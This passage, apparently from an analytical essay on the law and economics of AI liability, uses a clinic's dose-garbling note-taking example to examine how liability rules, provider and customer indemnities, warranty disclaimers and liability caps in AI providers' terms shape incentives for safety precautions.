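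A large customer is better placed than the software firm on most of these points. A hospital group with 200 clinics, each facing the figures in the example, would gain $1 million a year from the bargain instead of $5,000, enough to justify paying for lawyers and a proper test. The comparison below is a judgement based on the economics, because none of these economists studied real negotiations over AI models.

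| What the argument requires | Small firm on standard terms | Large customer with its own contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm can confirm the other's care | Usually fails | May hold for measured error rates, seldom for training |
| Both know the risk | Often fails | More likely after a long trial |
| The firms can negotiate | Usually fails | Usually holds |
| The firms pay for the whole harm | Fails if the liable firm has few assets | May hold, if victims can prove their claims |

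Coase's argument therefore fits some contracts between a provider and a bank or hospital group fairly well, but it fits the contract in the clinic case poorly.

### Making the provider pay the shortfall

Hay and Spier ask what the law should do when the buyer of a product harms someone else and cannot pay. Their examples are guns and lawnmowers, but the software firm corresponds to their buyer and the patient to the injured bystander. In their model, manufacturers compete on price and safety. The buyer sees how safe each product is, decides how much to buy, and then decides how carefully to use it.

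If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to hold them alone liable. They will use the product carefully and pay extra for safe designs, so competition gives manufacturers a reason to offer those designs. If buyers cannot pay for all the harm, they will want cheap, dangerous products, and manufacturers will sell them. The best form of strict liability then makes buyers pay as much as they can and manufacturers pay the rest.

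In the clinic case, the software firm would pay the first $1 million and the provider the other $4 million. The provider would now make the fix, because it would cut the provider's expected damages from $80,000 to $40,000. The software firm would still skip the check, because the check would cost $30,000 and save the firm only $9,000. The total cost would be $70,000, which is $15,000 more than if both took precautions.

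Hay and Spier treat such a shortfall in the buyer's care as unavoidable because their theory assumes that manufacturers cannot observe or control what buyers do. That is true of lawnmowers, but a provider that hosts its model may be able to make the check a condition of access and ask for evidence that it is running. The provider would have good reason to do so, since the check would save it $36,000 a year, more than the check costs. Hay and Spier also assume that the buyer can see how safe the product is, which fits a foundation model less well than a lawnmower.

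Hay and Spier also show how the rule can go wrong. In one example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one values it at $310.01 and will cause $300 of harm. If manufacturers are not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If they are liable, they must charge $13 to cover the average harm, and the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyer remains. Similarly, a provider that had to cover injuries to patients might drive away firms that write advertising copy, unless it could charge medical customers more.

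If manufacturers cannot tell which buyers can pay for the harm they cause and which cannot, the rule also leads solvent buyers to purchase products that are safer than is worthwhile. Hay and Spier assume perfect competition and ignore legal costs. Few companies sell the most capable foundation models, so the assumption of perfect competition fits that market poorly.

### Providers that can turn customers away

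A provider can also reduce harm by refusing to supply dangerous customers. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses this choice for online platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. Some of the firms that want access to a platform are harmful, and the platform cannot tell which without investigating. It sets a price for access and decides how much to spend on finding and blocking harmful firms. In the main version of the theory, the users who may get hurt cannot choose whether a firm reaches them, which is roughly the patient's position.

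If the firms can pay for all the harm they cause, liability drives the harmful ones away and the platform does not need to be liable. If they cannot pay, the right amount of liability for the platform may be less than the unpaid part of the harm. A new example, separate from the clinic case, shows why. A careful firm's product would earn $50,000 a year before access fees and damages, with a 0.1% chance of a $5 million injury. A reckless firm's product would earn $88,000, with a 2% chance of the same injury. Its expected harm is $100,000 a year, so it leaves society $12,000 a year worse off.

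Each firm can pay at most $1 million in damages. The provider charges $49,000, the most that the careful firm will pay, and the reckless firm buys access too. If the provider is not liable, it earns $49,000 from the reckless firm and has no reason to look for such customers. If it owes the remaining $4 million, it loses $31,000 a year on every reckless customer it keeps. It will then spend too much on preventing a $12,000 loss to society, because it ignores the $19,000 profit that the reckless firm loses when it is cut off. Under Hua and Spier's formula, the provider's liability should be $3.05 million, at which it loses exactly $12,000 on each reckless customer.

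If each firm could pay $2.5 million, the reckless firm would pay at most $38,000 for access and the careful firm at most $47,500. A provider could therefore keep the reckless firm out by charging $47,500, without investigating either firm. But unless the provider was liable too, it might prefer to charge less and serve both.

Hua and Spier reach the same conclusion as Coase and Hamada for shopping platforms, where users choose whether to buy. If buyers can see how thoroughly the platform screens its sellers, and take all the harm into account, making the platform liable changes neither its screening nor its profit. Liability does matter if buyers cannot see the screening or if part of the harm falls on someone else. For example, a clinic choosing a note-taking product may consider its own legal bills but give much less weight to losses that patients never recover.

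*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a platform that decides how to share liability with its sellers. In the model, the platform accepts none, because accepting some would lead the sellers to spend less on safety. Forcing it to accept some can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help if the platform has little market power or faces competition.

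Unlike a model provider, a platform doesn't make the product. Hua and Spier's platform can only set a price and block firms, and in the main version of their theory a harmful firm cannot become careful. Their results are therefore a better guide to vetting customers than to making a model copy numbers accurately.

### Bargaining first and building later

Two papers apply the economics of bargaining to AI supply chains. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a provider and an integrator that first agree how to share a product's revenue. The provider then builds a model with a certain level of performance, and the integrator decides how much to improve it. Each pays for its own work, and each further improvement costs more than the last. A better product brings in more revenue.

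Even a provider that could dictate the terms would sometimes do best by leaving the integrator a share of the revenue. If improvements cost the integrator half as much as they cost the provider, the provider does best by keeping two thirds, because keeping more would give the integrator too little reason to improve the model. When there are many integrators, some improve the model, others sell it unchanged, and the rest stay out of the market. Laufer and colleagues assume that all the firms know each other's costs, and their theory doesn't include victims or damages. But it shows that when a contract can divide revenue but can't specify effort, both firms do less than a single company would, because each receives only part of the revenue its work brings in.

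Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms then agree on how to share the revenue, the provider builds the model, and the integrator either adds to the model's safety or withdraws. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue rises in proportion to it, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The results below assume the firms split the revenue equally.

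| Rule | Provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 the firms would have reached without it. The integrator has to reach 0.49 wherever it starts from, so the provider can add nothing and still collect half the revenue. The integrator accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, and one near the bottom of that range makes the product about a quarter less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this way however the firms share the revenue, as long as each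 gets some. A minimum above the level the firms would have reached by themselves cannot backfire.

Regulation that sets minimum safety levels for both the provider and the integrator can double safety and raise each firm's profit by a third. The firms cannot achieve this by agreement, because once the provider has built a safer model, the integrator earns more by adding less safety than it promised. Regulation makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for it. A contract with a measurable safety standard and a large enough penalty would also make the promise credible, but their theory leaves out such contracts. It therefore describes small customers on standard terms better than it describes a hospital group that can test what it buys.

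In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer says the theory does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. A minimum standard also differs from liability because it requires the integrator to make up whatever safety the provider leaves out, whereas a liable software firm does so only if that costs less than the damages it avoids. The backfiring result also assumes that safety added by one firm can fully replace safety added by the other, but the dose check catches only some of the model's errors. A court could still produce a similar result if it judged the software firm by a fixed error rate and ignored the provider.

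Laufer argues that lawmakers should ask which contributions a product needs and how a rule for one firm will change what the others do, rather than which single firm is best placed to prevent a harm. This argument holds in the case of the wrong dose, but it is too sweeping for a bad system prompt, because preventing one is almost entirely up to the integrator.

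## Indemnities for lawsuits by third parties

The standard terms that a small software firm accepts usually contain two indemnities. The model provider agrees to cover certain lawsuits against the firm, and the firm agrees to cover certain lawsuits against the provider. The liability cap, which limits most other claims between the two companies to about a year's fees, usually doesn't apply to these indemnities, so who pays the largest bills can depend on them.

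Suppose a publisher sues the software firm because its generated notes copy passages from a drug handbook, and a court awards $5 million. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the provider would have to pay the whole award unless an exclusion applied. The indemnity would not cover any of a $5 million award to the patient who received the wrong dose.

### Who gets a defence and who runs it

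Anthropic's promise protects the customer, its personnel and its successors. The clinic has no contract with Anthropic, so if the publisher sued the clinic instead, Anthropic would have no duty to defend it. The clinic would depend on whatever the software firm had promised, which might be nothing. For example, IPsoft, a business-software company, does not agree to cover lawsuits claiming that AI output infringes someone's rights.

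Anthropic's indemnity applies when a third party alleges that the customer's paid use of the service, or the output from that use, violates an intellectual property right. It also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. Anthropic covers only settlements it has approved, so a customer who settles without approval will probably have to pay for the settlement itself.

The party that pays also runs the defence. Anthropic chooses the lawyers, sets the strategy and negotiates any settlement, though the customer can reject a settlement that requires the customer to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar and lets the customer take part at its own expense. The provider is usually the better defender because it knows its training data and may face the same argument from many claimants. But it may want to spend years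 establishing that its training was lawful, while the customer may want the case over before its next fundraising round.

An indemnity doesn't guarantee that the customer can keep its product. If OpenAI expects an infringement claim, it must try to buy the necessary rights or replace the service. If neither is practical, it can end the agreement and refund any prepaid fees. A firm that has built its only product on one model could lose more from the termination than from the lawsuit.

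### Why the promises stop at intellectual property

The standard indemnities that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer for their AI services cover intellectual property claims, but not claims over injury, defamation, discrimination or wrong advice. Microsoft's commitment concerns copyright, and Google Cloud offers one indemnity for its use of training data and another for generated output. Amazon announced a similar promise for its own models in late 2023.

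These promises are fairly new. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property but excluded claims arising from "Customer Content", which included the model's output. A customer sued over a passage the model had written therefore had no cover. The liability cap also applied to the indemnity, so OpenAI would pay no more than a year's fees even on a covered claim.

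Microsoft went further the next month, promising to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants and to pay any judgment or settlement (InfoQ, 2023). A class action over GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's tool for writing code, had begun the year before. By 14 November, a new version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) expressly covered claims about training data, no longer had a blanket exclusion for output, and lifted the cap on indemnities.

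The indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 agreement again excludes claims arising from output and no longer mentions training data. Separate service terms, however, promise to cover claims that output infringes someone's rights. OpenAI can't materially reduce that promise without the customer's written consent, which gives the customer some security in a market where standard terms change often.

It makes economic sense for providers to carry this risk, because they choose the training data and customers can't inspect it. The sums can be enormous. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But no customer was a defendant, and the case concerned how Anthropic got the books rather than what its models wrote, so it is better evidence of what careless data collection can cost a provider than of what indemnifying customers costs.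 The indemnity may be fairly cheap, because a provider has to defend its training methods in court anyway.

The same reasoning supports some provider liability for the wrong dose, since only the provider can make the $20,000 fix. Commercial pressure partly explains the difference. Microsoft said it extended its commitment to cover the output of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, in order to address customers' concerns about intellectual property. Customers who fear a copyright suit can refuse to buy until the provider offers protection, but the clinic's patients can't put that pressure on the provider.

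A large buyer may be able to negotiate a broader indemnity. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* advises that indemnities in these contracts expressly address claims about algorithmic bias, and warns that vendors may resist broad promises. The hospital group with 200 clinics could press for such a clause, but the small software firm probably could not.

Even for copyright, cover depends on which service a customer uses. In April, Google Cloud's (2026) list of protected services named only Google's own models under its main interface for developers. The copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* also covers only customers who have paid, which excludes free trials. Google terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* offer no indemnity for products that Google has not fully released, and OpenAI offers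 none for its test versions. Customers therefore carry the whole risk for the newest features, although the provider almost certainly knows more about those features than they do. They can avoid that risk by waiting for the full release.

### Exclusions that reward care and exclusions that only narrow cover

A fully insured customer has less reason to be careful, so a good indemnity should exclude harm that the customer could easily have prevented. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain six exclusions from its indemnity for output. Anthropic has six specific exclusions, plus a general one for fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breaches of the agreement. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each exclusion gives the customer a reason to take care.

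| What can remove cover | OpenAI | Anthropic | Does it reward the customer's care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer knew or should have known of the infringement | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the customer can stop using the text |
| The customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features | Yes | Not listed | Yes, if the provider explains which features matter |
| The customer's own inputs or data | Only if the customer had no right to use them | Whenever the claim arises from them | Yes for OpenAI; Anthropic's wording can also catch a careful customer |
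| Changes to the output, or its combination with other products | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Use of the output as a trademark in business | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the customer can search for similar marks |
| Content from another company's offering | Yes | Not listed | Seldom, beyond the choice of supplier |
| Use of a patented invention that the output describes | Not listed | Yes | Partly, since the customer can check before building it |
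| The customer's fraud, lawbreaking or breach of contract | Not listed among the six | Yes | Mostly |

A reasonable exclusion, such as the one for trademarks, can still leave a careful customer exposed. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a business that asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one that resembles an existing trademark. Microsoft's commitment doesn't cover the resulting claim. The business is better placed than Microsoft to search for similar logos, because it knows what it sells and where. But it pays for the claim even if it searched thoroughly and missed the trademark.

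Rules that depend on what the customer knows work best when the customer can tell exactly when its duty begins. Google's clause removes cover if the customer keeps using output after the rights owner has complained, a rule that takes little effort to follow. A "should have known" standard is vaguer and could leave the software firm unsure whether it has to search every note for copied text.

The exclusion for modified or combined output causes integrators the most trouble, because nearly all of them do both. The software firm reformats each note, places it in the patient's record and lets the doctor edit it. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's wording, any of these steps removes cover, even if the model copied the handbook word for word and the firm changed only the font. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, since OpenAI sells API access so that customers can build its models into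 their own products.

Anthropic's exclusions are narrower, applying only "to the extent" that a claim arises from the change or combination, so Anthropic should still have to cover a claim over a passage that the model copied by itself. OpenAI's main agreement uses the same limit for claims about the service, which suggests that OpenAI could use it for output too. The limit matters for safety as well as fairness. The dose check is a product that OpenAI didn't supply, and a doctor who corrects a dose modifies the output. Under a literal reading of the broad wording, a firm that adds such precautions against injury would risk losing its protection against copyright claims.

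### Safeguards as a condition of cover

Microsoft attaches the clearest safety conditions. Its 2023 promise applied only if customers used the guardrails and content filters built into its products. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* also requires customers who build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service to test for output that reproduces other people's content, for example by deliberately trying to provoke it. They must deal with any significant copying that continues, keep a report of the results, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arrives.

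An example with invented figures shows why the conditions help. Suppose a copyright claim would cost $2 million, and the chance of one is 1% a year without testing and 0.2% with it. Testing costs the customer $10,000 a year and reduces the expected loss by $16,000. If Microsoft covered every claim unconditionally, the customer would gain nothing by testing, so it wouldn't test. Under the conditional promise, a customer that skips testing bears an expected loss of $20,000 a year, so it tests. Microsoft still bears the remaining $4,000, which gives it a reason to improve its own filters.

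This works much like the negligence rule that performed best in the clinic example, and it avoids some of that rule's practical problems. Under a negligence rule, a court has to work out years later what care was reasonable, whereas Microsoft states most of its requirements in advance and the customer writes its report before anyone sues. The parties could still disagree about what counts as "significant" copying. Microsoft also writes the conditions itself, and a provider could use long or unclear conditions to avoid paying. A small firm might lose its cover because it did the tests but lost the report.

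A provider could use the same method for injuries. Suppose the law makes only the software firm liable for wrong doses, and the provider promises to pay those claims as long as the firm runs its $30,000 check. The firm would run the check, because otherwise it would face at least $50,000 a year in expected damages. The provider would then face $30,000 in expected damages if it did nothing, or a total of $25,000 in damages and repair costs if it made its fix, so it would make the fix. Together, the two precautions would bring the total cost to its minimum of $55,000. The provider could raise its price by $25,000 to cover its costs, and the software firm would still be $5,000 a year better off than if it ran the check and bore the remaining risk alone.

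None of the standard terms offers this indemnity. The provider would have to confirm that the check was running, and a single flaw in its model could bring claims from many clinics at once. The indemnity would appeal most to customers with dangerous uses, so the provider would need to charge them more. It would not persuade a firm with only $1 million to run the check, because such a firm does better not to. The provider would therefore have to require the check for access to the model, as well as for the indemnity.

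### When the customer must defend the provider

The customer's promise to indemnify the provider, often called a reverse indemnity, has received less publicity. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against claims related to their inputs and other data. They must also defend it against claims related to use that breaks its usage policy, its service-specific terms or certain restrictions, such as the ban on building competing models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also covers breaches by the customer, but it extends to any claim related to the customer's applications or content, which includes the model's output.

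The difference matters if the injured patient sues the provider directly.

| Lawsuit against the provider | Does Anthropic's customer have to pay? | Does OpenAI's customer have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient suffers harm from a wrong dose, and nobody broke the terms | Only if the claim relates to the inputs | Yes, on a literal reading |
| A person sues over false statements in generated text | Only if the claim relates to the inputs or a breach | Yes, on a literal reading |
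| A patient objects that the software firm uploaded a recording without permission | Yes | Yes |
| A user breaks the usage policy and harms someone | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's customer might still have to dispute whether its indemnity covers the wrong dose, because the recorded consultation is an input and "related to" is a loose test. OpenAI's customer is in a weaker position. The note-taking product is its application and the faulty note is its content, so its promise to indemnify OpenAI covers the claim on both grounds, even if the model's tendency to garble numbers caused the mistake. The clause contains no exception for OpenAI's own negligence. The customer would have some defence under California law, which governs the agreement for most customers outside Europe. California courts have often refused to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly required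 it.

If an arbitrator enforced the reverse indemnity in full, it could undo a well-designed liability rule. Under the negligence rule, a provider that skipped its fix while the software firm ran its check would expect to pay $30,000 a year, so it would spend $20,000 on the fix. With a reverse indemnity, the software firm pays that $30,000 instead. The provider then saves $20,000 by skipping the fix, and the total cost rises from $55,000 to $60,000. The indemnity does less damage when it covers harms that only the customer can prevent, such as those from uploading recordings without permission, and Anthropic's narrower list stays closer to such harms.

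A customer's promise to indemnify the provider is worth only as much as the customer can pay. If the software firm has only $1 million, it may go bankrupt, and the provider must pay the rest of the patient's award itself. The provider therefore still has some reason to take care. OpenAI's agreement gives control of the defence to whichever party is paying, so a small company could end up choosing the lawyers for a case against OpenAI.

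The changes of November 2023 gave customers strong protection against copyright claims but exposed them to unlimited liability to OpenAI for claims about their own products. Under the August terms, customers already indemnified OpenAI for claims about their applications and content, but they could owe no more than a year's fees ($300,000 for the software firm), except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The November terms narrowed the customer's indemnity from all content to inputs, but still covered applications and removed the cap for both sides. The 2025 agreement added output back and left the customer's indemnity uncapped.

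### The American Medical Association's objection

A software firm that has made such a promise has good reason to seek a similar one from the clinic. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, objects to this way of passing on losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the AMA's new framework divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnity clauses. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

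The AMA followed this in November by asking for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

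The objection to indemnities is strongest when the doctor could not have caught the mistake. The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check. Making the doctor or a small practice pay for that error would do little to prevent it and would weaken the developer's reason to have the system flag missing results.

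The proposed shield is harder to justify for the wrong dose, which a doctor could notice by reading the note. Its effect would depend on what "as intended" means. If the product's instructions require a doctor to confirm each dose, a doctor who skips that step loses the shield, so doctors have a good reason to read carefully. If the intended use is to accept the draft, the shield removes that reason. A vendor could also write instructions so demanding that no busy doctor would follow them, and then blame the doctor for nearly every error. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in reducing their liability, but its demand for performance data would help even without the shield. A clinic that knows how often a product gets doses wrong can decide how carefully to check them.

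## Warranty disclaimers and caps on damages

No standard indemnity covers the wrong dose. If the software firm pays the patient $5 million and wants some of it back, it has to claim against the provider under the rest of their contract. The standard terms make it hard to show that the provider broke a promise, rule out compensation for some kinds of loss, and cap whatever remains at a year's fees.

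### Supplying a model "as is"

When one business sells something to another, the law often adds promises that the contract doesn't mention, which American lawyers call implied warranties. For example, the product must be of ordinary quality and suit a purpose the buyer has explained to the seller. A company that supplies something "as is" withdraws these promises, so the customer takes the product with any faults it has.

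Anthropic supplies its service and the model's output "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They must also warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement adds one promise, that the services will match its documentation in all material respects. This would help the software firm only if the documentation described how accurately the model copies numbers. The agreement also excludes liability for customer content, which includes everything the model writes. OpenAI's service terms add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

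These disclaimers are partly honest, because nobody could truthfully promise that a language model will never make a mistake. But a provider could promise a measured error rate, such as no more than one wrong number in 10,000 on a published test. A customer could check that promise and make a claim if the model fell short. Neither company's standard terms include such a promise.

### Excluded losses and the twelve-month cap

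Both companies exclude indirect and consequential losses, meaning those caused by the effects of a failure rather than by the failure itself. If half the clinics cancel after the injury and the software firm loses $2 million in profit, the firm can recover none of it from Anthropic, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss.

The $5 million that the firm pays the patient is harder to classify. The provider would probably argue that this is a consequential loss too, because it arises from a third party's claim against the firm. If an arbitrator agreed, the firm would recover nothing.

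If the payment counts as a direct loss, the cap applies. Anthropic limits each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence or strict product liability. OpenAI also caps liability at a year's payments. The cap for the software firm is $300,000, but a firm that had signed up two months before the accident and paid $50,000 could recover no more than that. New customers, who have the least experience with the model, therefore also have the least protection.

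Anthropic's cap also protects the customer. If the patient sues the software firm, the firm can recover at most $300,000 from Anthropic. If the patient sues Anthropic and no indemnity applies, Anthropic can probably recover no more than $300,000 from the firm. Most of the loss then stays with whichever company the patient sued. Under OpenAI's agreement, the software firm bears at least $4.7 million in either case, because its promise to indemnify OpenAI has no cap.

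### What escapes the limits

| Situation | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's exclusion of indirect losses (2025) | OpenAI's cap (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party owes the other an indemnity | Do not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Breach of confidentiality | Apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Customer breaks the use restrictions | Apply | Does not protect the customer | Applies |
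| OpenAI breaks its security commitments | No equivalent term | Does not protect OpenAI | Applies |
| Customer owes OpenAI its fees | No equivalent term | Applies | Does not apply |

Gross negligence means extreme carelessness. A provider that doesn't spend $20,000 on a fix worth $25,000 has been careless, but few arbitrators would call that gross negligence. An arbitrator might if the provider knew that its model was garbling doses in medical notes and did nothing.

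OpenAI's 2025 agreement treats the two sides' breaches unevenly. Its use restrictions forbid customers to violate the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights, to bypass safety measures, or to let their users do any of these things. If a doctor at the clinic used the product in a forbidden way, the software firm could lose its protection against a claim for OpenAI's lost profits. OpenAI loses the same protection if it breaks its security commitments, but not if its model writes the wrong dose. The cap still limits a claim for lost profits to $300,000, which makes the difference smaller.

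This unevenness dates back at least to OpenAI's terms of November 2023. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes text in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) that has the same three exceptions to the cap as the 2025 version. In October, ConductAtlas still listed the twelve-month cap and an exclusion of indirect losses that protects both sides.

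American firms that handle patients' records need a further agreement with OpenAI under the health privacy law HIPAA. OpenAI's healthcare addendum of November 2024 raises the cap on its liability under the addendum to the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees. For the software firm, the cap would be $1 million. But OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for any advice, diagnosis or treatment that a patient receives, so the higher cap is more likely to help the firm if records leak than if a patient is given the wrong dose.

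The addendum also requires the software firm to test the model's accuracy for its own use, tell the clinic about the output's limitations, and make sure only qualified people use the output for healthcare. The firm is well placed to do all of this, but if it fails, it loses its protection against indirect losses, and the addendum doesn't cap what it may owe OpenAI.

### How the cap affects safety

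Even if the disclaimers had no effect and the provider would owe the full $5 million without a cap, the software firm can recover at most 6% of that, or $300,000, with the cap. If the firm already runs its check, the provider's fix would reduce the yearly chance of an injury from 0.6% to 0.1%. The fix would save the provider an expected $1,500 a year (0.5% of $300,000), but it costs $20,000.

| Cap on the provider's liability | Share of the loss | Provider's yearly saving from the fix |
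|---|---|---|
| $300,000, a year's fees | 6% | $1,500 |
| $1 million, as in the healthcare addendum | 20% | $5,000 |
| $4 million | 80% | $20,000 |
| No cap | 100% | $25,000 |

The cap would have to exceed $4 million, more than thirteen years' fees, to give the provider a financial reason to make the fix.

The software firm still has a strong reason to take care because it bears $4.7 million of the loss. Its $30,000 dose check saves it $65,800 a year, as long as it has enough money to pay the damages. The total cost is then $60,000 a year instead of $55,000, a fairly small waste. The cap is more harmful when the customer has no good precaution of its own. If no dose check were possible, the fix would reduce the total cost from $100,000 to $70,000 a year, but it would save the provider only $3,000, so the provider would leave it out and society would lose $30,000 a year.

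A provider may make the fix anyway to protect its reputation or keep its customers. It may also worry about a direct lawsuit from the patient, who never agreed to the cap. These pressures are weaker if the clinic never learns which model wrote the note, or if the software firm has promised to indemnify the provider.

### Why a provider might need a cap

A provider that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge for the risk of uses it neither sees nor controls. Raising everyone's prices to cover claims from medical uses could drive away customers that use the model only to write advertisements, as with the harmless buyers Hay and Spier describe.

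Many customers can also suffer losses at once. If one faulty update led to a $5 million injury at each of 100 medical customers, the provider could owe them $500 million without caps. With caps, it would owe at most $30 million, the amount those customers pay in a year. Each customer also knows its own field better than the provider does and can buy insurance designed for it.

This is a good argument for some cap, but a poor one for setting it at a year's fees. Fees mostly reflect how much text the model processes, and a model can state a dangerous dose in a few characters. OpenAI's healthcare addendum shows that a provider can offer a different cap to customers in a particular field.

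Suppose the provider offered a cap of just over $4 million to customers that run a dose check. The provider would then make the fix, and its yearly costs would rise by about $22,200. The software firm's expected losses would fall by about $27,200, so a price increase of $25,000 would leave both better off. The faulty update could still cost the provider about $400 million across 100 such customers, so the provider would also need insurance or an overall limit on what it pays for a single fault.

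### How common these terms are

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), the largest study of these clauses, covers the terms of 86 generative AI products, collected between January and May 2025. The products came from a venture-capital firm's list of popular websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Of the 86 sets of terms, 84 exclude or limit warranties, 73 purport to rule out negligence claims, and 58 cancel earlier promises and statements. Under the last kind of clause, a customer may be unable to rely on a salesperson's assurance that the model handles doses well. Fifty sets of terms contain all three kinds.

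Newman and Sawicki left out the big cloud services, such as Microsoft Azure AI, and several business products that rely heavily on private contracts. Their figures therefore reflect the terms that ordinary users and small firms accept better than those a hospital group negotiates.

The terms for consumer chatbots follow the same pattern. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had two people separately code the 6 November 2025 terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of accuracy or performance, even to paying users. None clearly described the service's features, which makes it harder for a customer to show that the service fell short of what the company agreed to supply.

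The amounts providers agree to pay vary more. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, quotes an Anthropic clause that caps liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's current commercial terms have no such minimum.

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their models "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI, was answering the argument that the EU needed to regulate only the firms at the end of the supply chain, because those firms would demand assurances from their suppliers. It found that the developers' terms gave those firms no enforceable assurances about quality or accuracy.

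That finding still largely applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, except for OpenAI's promise about its documentation. The institute's finding about customer indemnities, however, is out of date. In 2023, Anthropic required business customers to indemnify it against almost any claim related to their access. Its current terms require this only for claims about customers' data and certain breaches.

An even earlier study, by Edwards and colleagues, looked at 13 providers' terms in early 2023. They treat such terms as "private ordering", meaning rules that companies set by contract in place of public regulation. As Pandit and colleagues summarize it, the study found that providers left users with all the risk from copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Edwards and colleagues argued that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other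 people's posts. That description poorly fits a company whose model generates the content itself. Many business customers have gained copyright indemnities since then, but Newman and Sawicki find that ordinary users still have none.

Edwards and colleagues also asked whether competition would produce fairer terms or a few powerful companies would keep imposing terms that suit themselves. So far competition has done little to remove the disclaimers, but market power may not be the reason. ConductAtlas finds the same type of clause on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, including the retailer Target's. Choi and Spier's theory suggests that sellers may use disclaimers even in a competitive market, because promising more attracts the riskiest customers.

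### When the law refuses to enforce a cap

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject a limit on liability in a company's standard terms if the limit was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. The court considers, among other things, what resources the company had to meet a claim and whether it could have bought insurance. It can also consider whether the customer could have found a similar deal without the limit, so evidence that nearly every provider uses the same terms would help the customer challenge it.

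The Act also forbids businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. But in *Thompson v Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that this ban protects victims and doesn't stop two companies from agreeing which of them will ultimately bear the cost. So the cap on the software firm's recovery would probably only have to pass the reasonableness test.

Two English software cases show how courts have applied that test. In *St Albans v ICL*, faulty software from ICL, a computer company, overstated the number of local taxpayers, costing the council about £1.3 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000. In 1994 the judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 1996. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal enforced a limit of about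 £105,000 against a claim for £5.5 million. The two companies were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the deal. A small firm that accepted a provider's terms by clicking "I agree" is closer to the council's position.

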